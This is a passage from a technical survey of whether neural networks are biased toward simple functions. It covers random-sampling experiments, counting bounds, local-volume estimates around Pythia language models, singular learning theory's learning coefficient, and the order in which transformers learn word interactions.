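4. Multiply g by f in the cell where the walk now is, and add one visit to its tally.
5. When every cell has had a similar number of visits (for example, none below 80 per cent of the average), clear the tally and replace f with its square root.
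6. Repeat from step 2 until f is almost exactly 1.

If the current estimates are e⁵ for the present cell and e⁸ for the proposed one, the walk accepts the move with probability e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. It would always accept the reverse move. Each visit raises a cell's estimate and makes another visit less likely, so the walk moves toward cells it has visited less. The visits even out only when the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. Large values of f produce a rough estimate quickly, and smaller ones refine it. The result gives only the ratios between cells, not absolute numbers, but the ratios are enough to find the largest cell.

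### Small networks whose typical solutions beat training

Physicists call the logarithm of such a count the entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that a small network's highest-entropy states, which are the typical ones, had much higher test accuracy than normally trained states. It also found that typical accuracy rose with depth, the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result.

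Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended the idea to four kinds of task, including predicting house prices and recognising MNIST digits. For most of the tasks they combined the Wang-Landau algorithm with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as the positions of moving particles and updates all of them at every step. They compared typical networks with SGD-trained ones at the same training loss, and the typical networks generally did better on new data. On a polymer-property task, with the polymers given as strings of text, the typical networks were only slightly better or about equal. For that task the group kept a pretrained transformer fixed and sampled only the small network on top of it, so the result is little evidence about how solutions are distributed in a transformer's own weight space.

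Yang and colleagues compared networks of width 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 on an artificial regression task. The advantage shrank as the width grew and had disappeared at 1,000. This doesn't necessarily count against the volume hypothesis, since typical networks can match trained ones without beating them. But it makes the result harder to apply to large models, because networks used in practice have become wider.

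### More data, with binary weights

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the two sets of experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found that SGD did better, while Yang and colleagues used more and found that typical networks did better. To test the range in between, Pakman and colleagues ran the Wang-Landau algorithm on ten-class MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 30, 300 and 600 training images.

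The networks had one or two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Every weight was either +1 or −1, so the number of possible settings was finite, but the smallest network, with 75,958 weights, still had 2^75,958 of them, or about 10^22,866. The "deeper" network had an extra convolutional layer, and the "wider" one had 128 units instead of 64 in its hidden fully connected layer, for a total of 151,862 weights. At each step, the walk flipped the signs of three to nine weights and tested the new network on all the training and test images.

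To save time, they covered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a band about ten percentage points wide around the peak. They divided that band into overlapping sections, ran a walk for each section on a separate processor, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. Even so, each run with 300 or 600 images took 274 to 645 hours (roughly 11 to 27 days) and up to 969 million steps per walk.

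For comparison, they trained the same architectures with BinaryConnect, a method that keeps a continuous copy of each weight for the gradient steps but uses only its sign in the network. Each cell of the table gives the test accuracy of random sampling first, then that of gradient descent on the full training set:

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
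| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. All six gaps were smaller at 600 images than at 30, but most of the drop came before 300. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap for the deeper network on MNIST widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points. Against SGD with small batches, three of the six gaps grew between 300 and 600 images, but by about a point or less, well within the variation between training runs. With 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

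A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods improve, because both get closer to 100% accuracy. The ratio of their errors avoids this problem. On MNIST, with 30 images, random sampling made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent. With 600 images it made 1.9 to 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6. The trend that Pakman and colleagues report is therefore clear on Fashion-MNIST, but on MNIST it depends on how one measures the gap. The table also shows that random sampling with 600 images never reached the accuracy of gradient descent with 300.

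They also found that the distribution of test accuracy among networks that fit the data became narrower as the training set grew. Some of this narrowing follows from simple probability. A network with test accuracy Q fits m random training images with a probability of about Q^m, so on average

log g(fits all m, Q) ≈ log g₀(Q) + m log Q

where g₀(Q) counts all networks with test accuracy Q, whether they fit the training set or not. The curvature of the last term is −m/Q². Between 30 and 600 images, with the accuracies of the base network on MNIST, that term alone becomes about three times as sharply curved. The same term moves the peak toward higher accuracy, because each additional example removes a larger share of the bad networks than of the good ones. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), Fan, Sandlund and Ko studied individual solutions and found that more training data shrinks their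 volumes. The shrinking matters less for guess and check than which solutions shrink fastest.

The amount of data cannot fully explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Yang and colleagues used only 250 training images in their MNIST experiment, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues still found gradient descent 8 to 17 points ahead. But Yang and colleagues' network had only 362 weights, or about 1.4 per image, while the smallest binary network had 127 per image even with 600 images. The number of examples relative to network size may therefore matter more than the number of examples alone. That would also fit the finding that the advantage disappears in wide networks. However, nobody has varied the number of examples and network size separately, and the studies also differ in their type of weights.

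### Why the number of examples grows only with log(1/p)

Guess and check may need an astronomical number of draws, yet it can get by with a modest number of examples. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a precise version of this. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target function, with no errors on any input. With probability at least 1 − δ, guess and check ends at a network with an error below ε if the number of training examples is more than

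[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

To see why, suppose we draw the sequence of random networks before seeing the training set. The target function appears after about 1/p draws and fits any training set, so guess and check stops there at the latest and effectively chooses from about 1/p candidates. A candidate with an error of at least ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN). The chance that any such candidate fits is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p, which becomes small once N is larger than ln(1/p)/ε. The remaining term in the formula accounts for the possibility that the target appears unusually late.

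For p = 10^−20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 570 examples. For a target 10^20 times rarer, with p = 10^−40, it gives about 1,030. The number of examples therefore less than doubles, although the number of draws needed may increase by a factor of 10^20. The argument is closely related to the PAC-Bayes bound for image networks, with p in place of the larger probability that a random network fits the training set. The argument also limits the share of bad solutions. For p = 10^−20, solutions with an error above 10 per cent almost certainly make up less than 1 in 4,000 of the volume with 1,000 examples, and less than 1 in 70 billion with 2,000. Pakman and colleagues explain that Berchenko, one of the three, had reached the same view in *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) by studying a "naive algorithm" equivalent to guess and check.

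None of this is useful unless p is reasonably large. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that p is reasonably large when a much narrower network, called the teacher, can compute the target. Suppose each weight takes one of k values, including zero, with equal probability. A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 102,001 weights, counting the constants added to each unit's sum. Suppose the teacher has five hidden units. The large network computes the same function if five of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. That fixes 505 weights going into the five copies and 1,001 going into the output. The remaining 100,495 can take any values, because they go into the units whose outgoing weights are zero. So p is at least k^−1,506.

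With k = 16 and an error of 10 per cent, the formula then requires about 42,000 examples. The standard calculation, which treats every setting of the 102,001 weights as a separate candidate, would require about 2.8 million. The difference comes entirely from redundancy. When a function needs few of the weights, the others are free to vary, so far more settings produce that function. In this theorem, "simple" means computable by a narrow network, which is again a different measure from program length.

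The theorem assumes that a narrow teacher exists, which amounts to assuming that the task suits the architecture. It also covers only guess and check, so it provides no evidence that SGD behaves the same way. And the bound still grows with the size of the large network. In the worked case, each extra hidden unit adds one more outgoing weight that must be zero. In deeper networks, the weights from all the surplus units in one layer to every teacher unit in the next must be zero, so the number of these weights is the teacher's width times the extra width. Fewer parameters must be zero in networks where each unit has its own adjustable scaling factor, since setting that factor to zero can silence the unit.

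### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument breaks down for ordinary continuous weights, because the probability that 1,001 of them are exactly zero is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this problem for deep ReLU networks whose weights are uniform between two limits. They let every weight vary within a small interval around the value it needs, then showed that these errors do not grow too much on their way through the layers. If a network of width w and depth d can approximate the target, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples closely has an error of roughly

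wdWD/n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The error here is the probability that an output misses the target by more than a chosen tolerance. The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound improves on a simple count of them when wd is smaller than W. The extra factor of d comes from the way small errors can multiply from layer to layer, and it can be much smaller for targets that tolerate such errors well.

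Madhow and Wang also allowed some of the training labels to be wrong. The original argument then fails because the true function no longer fits the data. Their proof adds a few units to the small network that produce a narrow spike at each wrong example, so the enlarged network fits every label and matches the true function almost everywhere else. For a network of width W with a fraction η of wrong labels, the resulting bound on the error is roughly Wη. At width 100 with 1 per cent wrong labels, the bound is 1, which permits any error. Random sampling did much better than this in the Gaussian process experiment on MNIST with 20 per cent random labels. The theorem shows that random solutions can generalize despite some wrong labels, but at practical widths it is far too loose to explain how many.

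### A task on which width ruins random search

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check gets worse as width grows in matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a neural network. Upper bounds that grow with width do not prove this, because they may be loose. In matrix factorisation, the learner has to reconstruct a matrix from incomplete measurements, such as some of its entries, and represents it as a product of other matrices. The inner dimension of the product is the network's width, and the number of factors is its depth. The paper covers versions with and without nonlinear steps between the factors.

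For example, suppose the target is a two-by-two matrix with top row 1, 2 and bottom row 2, 4. The bottom row is twice the top row, so the matrix has rank one, the simplest structure a non-zero matrix can have. If the learner sees every entry except the 4, it can use the assumption of rank one to calculate the missing entry as 2 × 2/1 = 4.

Now let the network be a product of two random matrices with an inner dimension of n. Each entry of the product is

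(1/√n) Σ_k U_ik V_kj

with independent Gaussian values for U and V. As n grows, the four entries become independent Gaussian variables. Keeping only the products that match the three known entries then gives no information about the fourth, which remains a random number centred on zero. Alexander and colleagues proved that the error of guess and check approaches that of a random guess as the width grows. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find matrices of low rank and so recovers the missing entry. According to the group, this was the first setting in which anyone had proved guess and check inferior to gradient descent.

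Depth has the opposite effect. In a product of many random matrices, one direction dominates, so the product is nearly rank one before the learner sees any data. A product that matches the known entries 1, 2 and 2 must then have a fourth entry close to 4. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as depth grows, and their experiments agreed with both theorems.

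The result on width is compatible with the low error of infinitely wide networks on MNIST because the inputs differ between the two tasks. Two pictures of a 7 share many bright pixels, so a random network gives them correlated outputs however wide it is, and a label for one is evidence about the other. Different entries in the linear matrix task have no such overlap. In the infinite-width limit they are independent under the prior, so the known entries give no information about a missing one. To predict it, a wide network has to learn features that capture the shared structure of the rows and columns. Wide random networks can therefore generalise when similar inputs already have similar labels, but they fail when the network must learn the relevant similarity.

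Width has a milder effect in image experiments. Peleg and Hein found that it had no clear effect on guess and check. In the binary networks, the wider version was better by about one to two and a half points in five of the six comparisons and 0.1 points worse in the other. Depth helped the binary networks in some cases and hurt in others. The only pattern common to the matrix theorems and Peleg and Hein's experiments is that gradient descent can exploit width in ways that random sampling cannot. A larger network may therefore generalise better than a smaller one even if its prior is no more favourable, and measuring the prior alone would not reveal the improvement.

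## Measuring volume around trained language models

Pakman and colleagues estimated how many settings of a binary network's weights reach each combination of training and test accuracy. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token instead of a single label, so there is no short list of labellings to count. Researchers instead start from a single trained network and estimate how much of the surrounding weight space produces almost the same behavior. They reason that a function that occupies a large share of weight space should also occupy a large region around a network that computes it.

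### The neighbourhood of a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group, call the trained weights θ the anchor. Another setting θ′ belongs to the anchor's neighbourhood if the network's behaviour stays within a fixed tolerance all the way along the straight line from θ to θ′. They measure the change in behaviour with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over a sample of inputs x:

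D(θ′) = average over x of Σ_y p(y|x; θ) ln[p(y|x; θ) / p(y|x; θ′)]

The sum is over all possible outputs y, such as the possible next tokens, and D is measured in nats. Most of the experiments use a tolerance of 0.01 nats. For example, if the anchor gives two tokens a probability of 50 per cent each, a network that gives them 43 and 57 per cent is about 0.01 nats from the anchor.

The ordinary volume of such a neighbourhood can be infinite. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without effect. Scherlis and Belrose therefore define "local volume" as the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution land in the neighbourhood. This resembles P(f), but it includes slightly different functions and covers only one region of weight space.

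### Rays, and why they miss most of the volume

To estimate the volume, the researchers pick a random direction u from the anchor and search along it for the distance r(u) at which D reaches the tolerance. For a network with n weights,

volume = V_n × average of r(u)ⁿ

where V_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. (The weighted version replaces r(u)ⁿ with an integral along the ray.)

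The exponent makes the average very hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1 per cent larger adds about 10^4,321 times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume can lie along rare directions in which r is large, and a sample of a thousand rays will miss them.

Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. A typical random ray is only about 1.4 long, because the short axes limit its length, while a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of 10. With 1,000 weights, a typical estimate is therefore too low by about 850 orders of magnitude. Large overestimates are much less likely, since the chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. Scherlis and Belrose treat each estimate as a lower bound, and when two methods disagree about the same network,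 they trust the larger figure.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate with importance sampling, which chooses long directions more often and then corrects for the bias. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P that stretches it toward flatter directions, giving v = Pu, and divide the ray's contribution by |v|ⁿ. For a perfect ellipsoid, the right matrix would give the exact volume from a single ray. For large networks, they build P from the average squared gradient of each weight, which the Adam optimiser already records. On a small network with 4,810 weights, this worked much better than using the full matrix of curvatures, which hardly improved on random rays. They found that surprising and could not explain it.

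### One in 10^360,000,000

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI released together with saved copies from throughout their training. For the version with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one is about

10^(−3.6 × 10^8)

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. They measured the change in behaviour on 20 passages of text, 10,926 tokens in all.

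Since an event of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to specify, the Pythia figure corresponds to 3.6 × 10^8 × 3.32, or about 1.2 billion bits (150 megabytes). Suppose a sender and a receiver both know the architecture and the distribution of initial weights. This is roughly how much the sender must transmit for the receiver to reconstruct a network that behaves like Pythia. The sender could then transmit a set of texts in a code based on the network's predictions, in which likely texts are short. The minimum description length principle favours the model with the smallest total:

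total bits = −log₂(local volume) + Σ −log₂ p(text)

A network that can be specified in few bits and still predicts well has found real patterns, so it should generalise. "Simple" here means that someone who already has the architecture needs few bits to specify the network, which is different from the network having a short program.

The volume is a lower bound, so 1.2 billion bits is an upper bound, and it seems to be a loose one. It comes to almost 40 bits per weight, whereas a standard file stores each weight in 16 bits, or about half a billion bits in total. Either the rays still miss most of the volume, or training has moved the weights so far outside their initial range that specifying them under the initial distribution takes many bits. The figure also depends on the tolerance, but only modestly. The volume shrank roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to the power n/2, so a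 tolerance a hundred times stricter would add about 31 million zeros to the 360 million.

Every particular behaviour of a large network is improbable, so a tiny probability is not evidence against simplicity bias. The bias is about how probable a network is relative to others that fit the same data. Pythia was compared only with earlier stages of its own training. Its local volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly, so its description grew longer as it learned. This pattern is consistent with a network that starts with a simple function and adds detail, but almost any network that learns something would show it too.

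### Networks trained to generalise badly

Scherlis and Belrose compared good and bad solutions using an image classifier. They trained a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new ones.

The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, with or without importance sampling. The difference appeared even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the penalty held back its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's errors on new images also began to diverge from its errors on the poison set.

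This agrees with the claim that solutions that generalise badly take up less weight space. But it is a fairly easy test, because the poisoned network had to meet extra, arbitrary requirements, and adding requirements usually shrinks the region of weight space that meets them all. Nobody has reported the same comparison for Pythia.

### More data leads to smaller volumes

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained the same architecture on different amounts of correctly labelled data, then measured the volume around each resulting network using the smallest dataset. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 could also have found it. They defined the neighbourhood by training loss instead of KL divergence, with a cutoff of 0.1 for images, and used 500 random rays per network.

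On the 60-digit dataset, networks trained on just those digits had much larger volumes than networks trained on all the data. They also generalised far worse, with 67.5 per cent test accuracy compared with 97.7 per cent. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where the test accuracies were 19.7 and 52.8 per cent. At every dataset size tested on these images, training found solutions with larger volumes than those found with more data.

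These results support the idea that training ends in large regions, but contradict the idea that a larger region always means better generalisation. A simplicity bias would predict that volume can favour the wrong solution when data are scarce. Sixty digits are compatible with rules much simpler than the one that recognises handwriting, and a learner that prefers simple rules will choose one of those until more examples exclude it.

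Adding training data reduced the volume of nearly every solution, and the volumes of those that generalised poorly shrank fastest. On MNIST, the length of the longest ray from each trained network fell as D^−0.18, where D is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data shortened this ray by about a third. Since volume in n dimensions scales with the nth power of the radius, the volume fell by about 0.18n orders of magnitude. Adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the volumes more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. Correct labels therefore seem easier for these networks to fit, which is good evidence that the architectures suit the tasks.

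The pattern did not hold on two artificial tasks, separating points on interleaved spirals and arithmetic modulo 97. With enough examples, training found solutions with smaller volumes than those trained on more data, though the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Fan, Sandlund and Ko suggest that there may be many such solutions with a large combined volume. That is possible, but measuring the volume around one network at a time cannot test it.

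Modular arithmetic also produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with treating volume as a measure of simplicity. When training continued from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose sharply and the volume fell steadily. Other studies had found that networks at the end of this process use a short, regular algorithm. If this network did too, its simple solution had less volume around it than the memorised one. Fan, Sandlund and Ko did not test language models, so it is unknown which of these patterns such models follow.

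### The local learning coefficient

A different measure concerns how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings compute the same thing. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the formal definition. Take a ball around trained weights w* in which no point has a lower loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in it whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

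V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m a whole number that matters much less than λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance costs about λ more bits of precision.

Examples with one or two weights show what λ counts:

| Extra loss near w* | Region with extra loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | disc of area πε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | strip of width proportional to √ε | 1/2 |
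| u⁴ (one weight) | interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the second row, raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so only one direction counts. If every direction in a network with n weights curves upward like a parabola, λ is n/2. Redundant or very flat directions lower λ.

For a Bayesian learner with n examples (n now counts data, not weights), the cost of a solution is roughly

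n × loss + λ ln n

and the posterior concentrates on the solution with the lowest cost. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 100, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 200. The posterior favours the first up to about 117,000 examples and the second beyond that. When the losses are equal, the lower λ wins. *Patterning* (2026) treats λ as the complexity that determines which of several equally good algorithms the posterior prefers.

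### Estimates for transformers

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer. The standard estimator takes small, noisy gradient steps around the trained weights, with a pull back toward them, and records how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at w*)

The constant β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, calculated λ̂ for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, apparently the largest models with published values of λ̂. They then rounded the weights and compared λ̂ with the number of allowed values per weight at which the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher λ̂ needed finer rounding. Over selected stretches of training, the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98 or more.

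The fit is less impressive than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and would be correlated even if they had little else in common. The estimates also seem implausibly small, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. The group's own formula for the bits needed per weight is about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where d is the number of weights. For the largest model, it gives less than a millionth of a bit, although rounding each weight to one of just two values would take a full bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic and use them only to compare stages in the training of one model.

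*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) suggests that the sampler is a likely cause. It studied all 154 saved checkpoints of a Pythia model with a billion weights. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the region around the trained model. Pulling the sampler toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this left the loss with almost no influence on the samples.

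They then imposed the limit directly and kept only changes that preserved the predictions. When the changes were about 2.5 per cent of a weight's typical size, ordinary curvature predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04 per cent. This suggests that the loss surface looks like a parabola very close to the trained model, and the special flatness the theory describes hardly shows there. Scherlis and Belrose's measurements agree. Their exponent of n/2 is about 15 million for the 31-million-weight Pythia, whereas the sampler's estimates are in the hundreds. They attribute such gaps to their use of KL divergence or to the Gaussian weighting, but the sampler drifting away from the trained model could be just as important.

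Smaller studies raise similar doubts about estimating the learning coefficient λ by sampling. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network after careful tuning, but 157 ± 57 with sampler settings taken from another network. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes λ exactly for polynomials in two variables and notes that the sampling method is not guaranteed to converge.

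The estimates do contain some information about what a model computes. Ji and colleagues disabled parts of the model to identify which ones match closing brackets to opening ones. They also estimated λ for each of the model's 144 parts, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the damage from disabling each part. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the same kind of local sampling to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers by how much people would like them, and tends to favour long, heavily formatted ones. They used the samples to estimate how each training example affected this bias, then reweighted the examples and trained again. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on cases where style pointed to the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent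 where style pointed to the right one. This suggests that local geometry can be useful for changing what a large model learns, but the experiment did not test whether the architecture favours simple functions.

### Does the coefficient explain which function a network prefers?

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the Oxford group's early papers on simplicity bias, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A Bayesian learner's preferences depend on its prior over weights and on its parameter-function map. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide range of maps, including maps that favour complicated functions. They also describe the limit of infinite data, where generalisation is not mysterious.

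A model with one weight w illustrates the objection. Suppose its output differs from function A by an amount proportional to w near w = 0, and from function B by an amount proportional to (w − 1)² near w = 1. With squared error, λ is 1/2 at A and 1/4 at B. If both functions fit the data equally well, the posterior puts more probability near B once the dataset is large enough. But λ would be the same whether A was a constant and B a complicated function, or the reverse. Skalse's own example was a 15-parameter model for fitting polynomials. He accepts that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but regards that as an extra assumption about their parameter-function map.

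Daniel Murfet, one of the theory's main proponents, was not sure that the polynomial example worked as intended, but accepted that such machines exist. In his replies to Skalse, he explained that λ measures how complex something is to represent with a particular model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the complexity of the function itself. He thought the theory came close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalise at all. He conceded that it does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, but argued that it narrows the question to why λ is low for those networks on those data.

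*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that the theory does take the map into account, and that the polynomial example depends on this. Foré is right that λ changes with the map. But a theorem that covers every map cannot show which functions a transformer's map favours, which is what simplicity bias is supposed to explain. Another commenter defends the focus on loss by pointing out that gradient descent acts on weights and has no access to the length of a program. That is a good reason to use λ to study training, but it does not make λ a measure of the prior over functions.

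### What lies outside the neighbourhood

Local measures leave out distant regions that compute the same function. Some of these are easy to count, such as those produced by reordering the hidden units of a layer, which changes the weights but not the function. A layer of 1,024 units has about 10^2,640 possible orders. Even with several such layers, reordering adds only tens of thousands of orders of magnitude to a Pythia estimate of minus 360 million orders of magnitude, and the factor is the same for nearly every network of that design. The serious omissions are regions that compute the function in a different way, or that connect to the anchor only along curved paths. Nobody knows how large these regions are, or whether simple functions have more of them.

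Local measures also need a network to start from, and gradient descent produced all the networks in these comparisons, including the poisoned ones. The comparisons therefore omit solutions that training never finds, but the claim that simple functions leave little volume for the alternatives is largely about those solutions.

Even perfect volumes would not settle whether training follows them. For two regions A and B with equally low training loss, Scherlis and Belrose write the ratio of the probabilities that training ends in each as

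log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ(A)/μ(B)] + log [d(A)/d(B)]

Here μ is the probability that random initial weights land in the region, and d is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. Before training, d is 1 everywhere, so only volume matters. In a simple model without noise, gradient descent concentrates the weights much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so d can come to differ between regions. Scherlis and Belrose expect the volume term to remain larger, but they estimated only volumes. They propose measuring the region of initial weights from which training leads to a given final behaviour, which would estimate the left-hand side directly.

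## Language modelling, regression and tasks where the simple answer is wrong

The posterior P_B(f|S) includes only functions that label the whole training set correctly. This works for photographs with one correct label each, but it fails for text, where the same words can have several continuations. After "she opened the", one document has "door" and another has "letter", and no function that gives a single answer can be right about both. A language model therefore outputs probabilities, and its loss never reaches zero. Since no network would label the whole training set correctly, P(S) would be 0.

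An image classifier usually trains on each example many times, whereas a language model may train on most of its text only once. The language model's loss on each new passage therefore measures how well it predicts unseen text, and it has little opportunity to memorise. Most long contexts never occur in the training text, and how the model predicts well after them still needs explaining.

### What replaces the zero-error rule

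The usual Bayesian solution is to weight each function by the probability it gives to the data:

P(f|S) ∝ P(f) × ∏ p_f(y_i|x_i)

Here p_f(y_i|x_i) is the probability that f assigns to the correct output on example i. If f assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1, the product is 1 when f fits every example and 0 otherwise, which is the original rule. The negative base-2 logarithm of the weight is a total in bits, of the same kind as in the minimum description length principle, with −log₂ P(f) for the function and −log₂ p_f(y_i|x_i) for each example.

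Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a cost of this form, with the length of the model's description in place of −log₂ P(f). For N examples, the expected cost is

L(f) + N × D(f)

plus an amount that is the same for every model. L(f) is the number of bits needed to describe f, and D(f) is the average number of bits per example that f wastes because its probabilities differ from the true ones.

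Suppose a simple model takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.10 bits more than necessary to encode each example, while a complex model takes 1,000 bits to describe and uses only 0.02 extra bits per example. The simple model gives the shorter total description of model and data up to 11,250 examples, and the complex one does beyond that. Simplicity therefore matters less as the data grow. With a trillion tokens, a model that takes a billion more bits to describe still gives a shorter total if it saves more than 0.001 bits per token.

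Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network, so Marty and colleagues estimate L(f) from learning curves. They train a network on the first part of the data, record its loss on the next part, add that part to the training set and repeat. The estimate is the sum of the recorded losses minus the final network's loss on the same examples. This method, called prequential coding, is closely related to the marginal likelihood in the error bounds for image networks, which also adds up a learner's mistakes over the course of learning.

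It also redefines a simple function as one that a given network learns from few examples, so whether a function is simple depends on the architecture and the optimiser. This measure makes it easier to predict what networks will learn, but the predictions provide little evidence about whether networks favour short programs.

### Small groups of words before large ones

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) studied which patterns in text a transformer learns first, sorting them by how many words interact. In a two-word interaction, a visible word makes some candidates for a missing word more likely, regardless of the other words. In a three-word interaction, the effect of one visible word depends on another; for example, "not" changes the effect of "happy".

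The group needed texts with interactions among only a chosen number of words, so they used a simplified transformer whose attention weights depend only on word positions and which squares the signal between layers. Squaring a sum of words produces products of two words, so each extra layer roughly doubles the number of words that can interact. With n layers, the limit is 2^(n−1) + 1 words, which is 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories. Each model then resampled the words of 620 test stories one at a time, in 20 passes, to produce what the group calls clones. One passage in the three-word clone reads "hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

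They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories, and tested it on the clones throughout training. Its loss was about the same on all the clones until around step 6,000. The loss hardly changed after about 10,000 steps on the three-word clone, levelled off at about 30,000 on the nine-word clone, and kept falling until the end of training on the 33-word clone. When a small GPT-style model was trained to predict the next token, its loss levelled off on the clones in the same sequence, within 500 steps on the low-order ones.

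The loss on the clones can level off before the model has finished learning the small interactions, because the model is also learning larger ones, and its predictions come to depend on these even though the clones do not contain them. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found that networks do well early in training on artificial data that match only the low-order statistics of the real data, then lose this ability. The order of learning is still well supported. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt had already found it in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), where convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 used the averages and covariances of the pixels before more complicated statistics.

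This is different evidence from a prior over functions. A prior concerns which function training ends at, whereas the order of learning concerns the route. Take a model with three weights and the output

a x₁ + b c x₁x₂

where each input is +1 or −1 and the target is x₁ + x₁x₂. All three weights start at 0.001 and follow the gradient of the squared error. The gradient for b is proportional to c, and the gradient for c is proportional to b, so both grow slowly at first. When a has reached 0.9, the product bc is still only about 0.0001. Later it also reaches 1. The model learned the simpler term first, but it ends at the same function as it would have in the opposite order.

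Rende and colleagues found a similar mechanism in a two-layer version of their simplified transformer. If all the weights start at zero, the last layer begins to learn pair interactions while the first layer gets no gradient. The training text may also contribute to the order in which the model learns interactions, because if interactions among a few tokens account for most of what is predictable, any method that reduces the loss quickly will learn them first.

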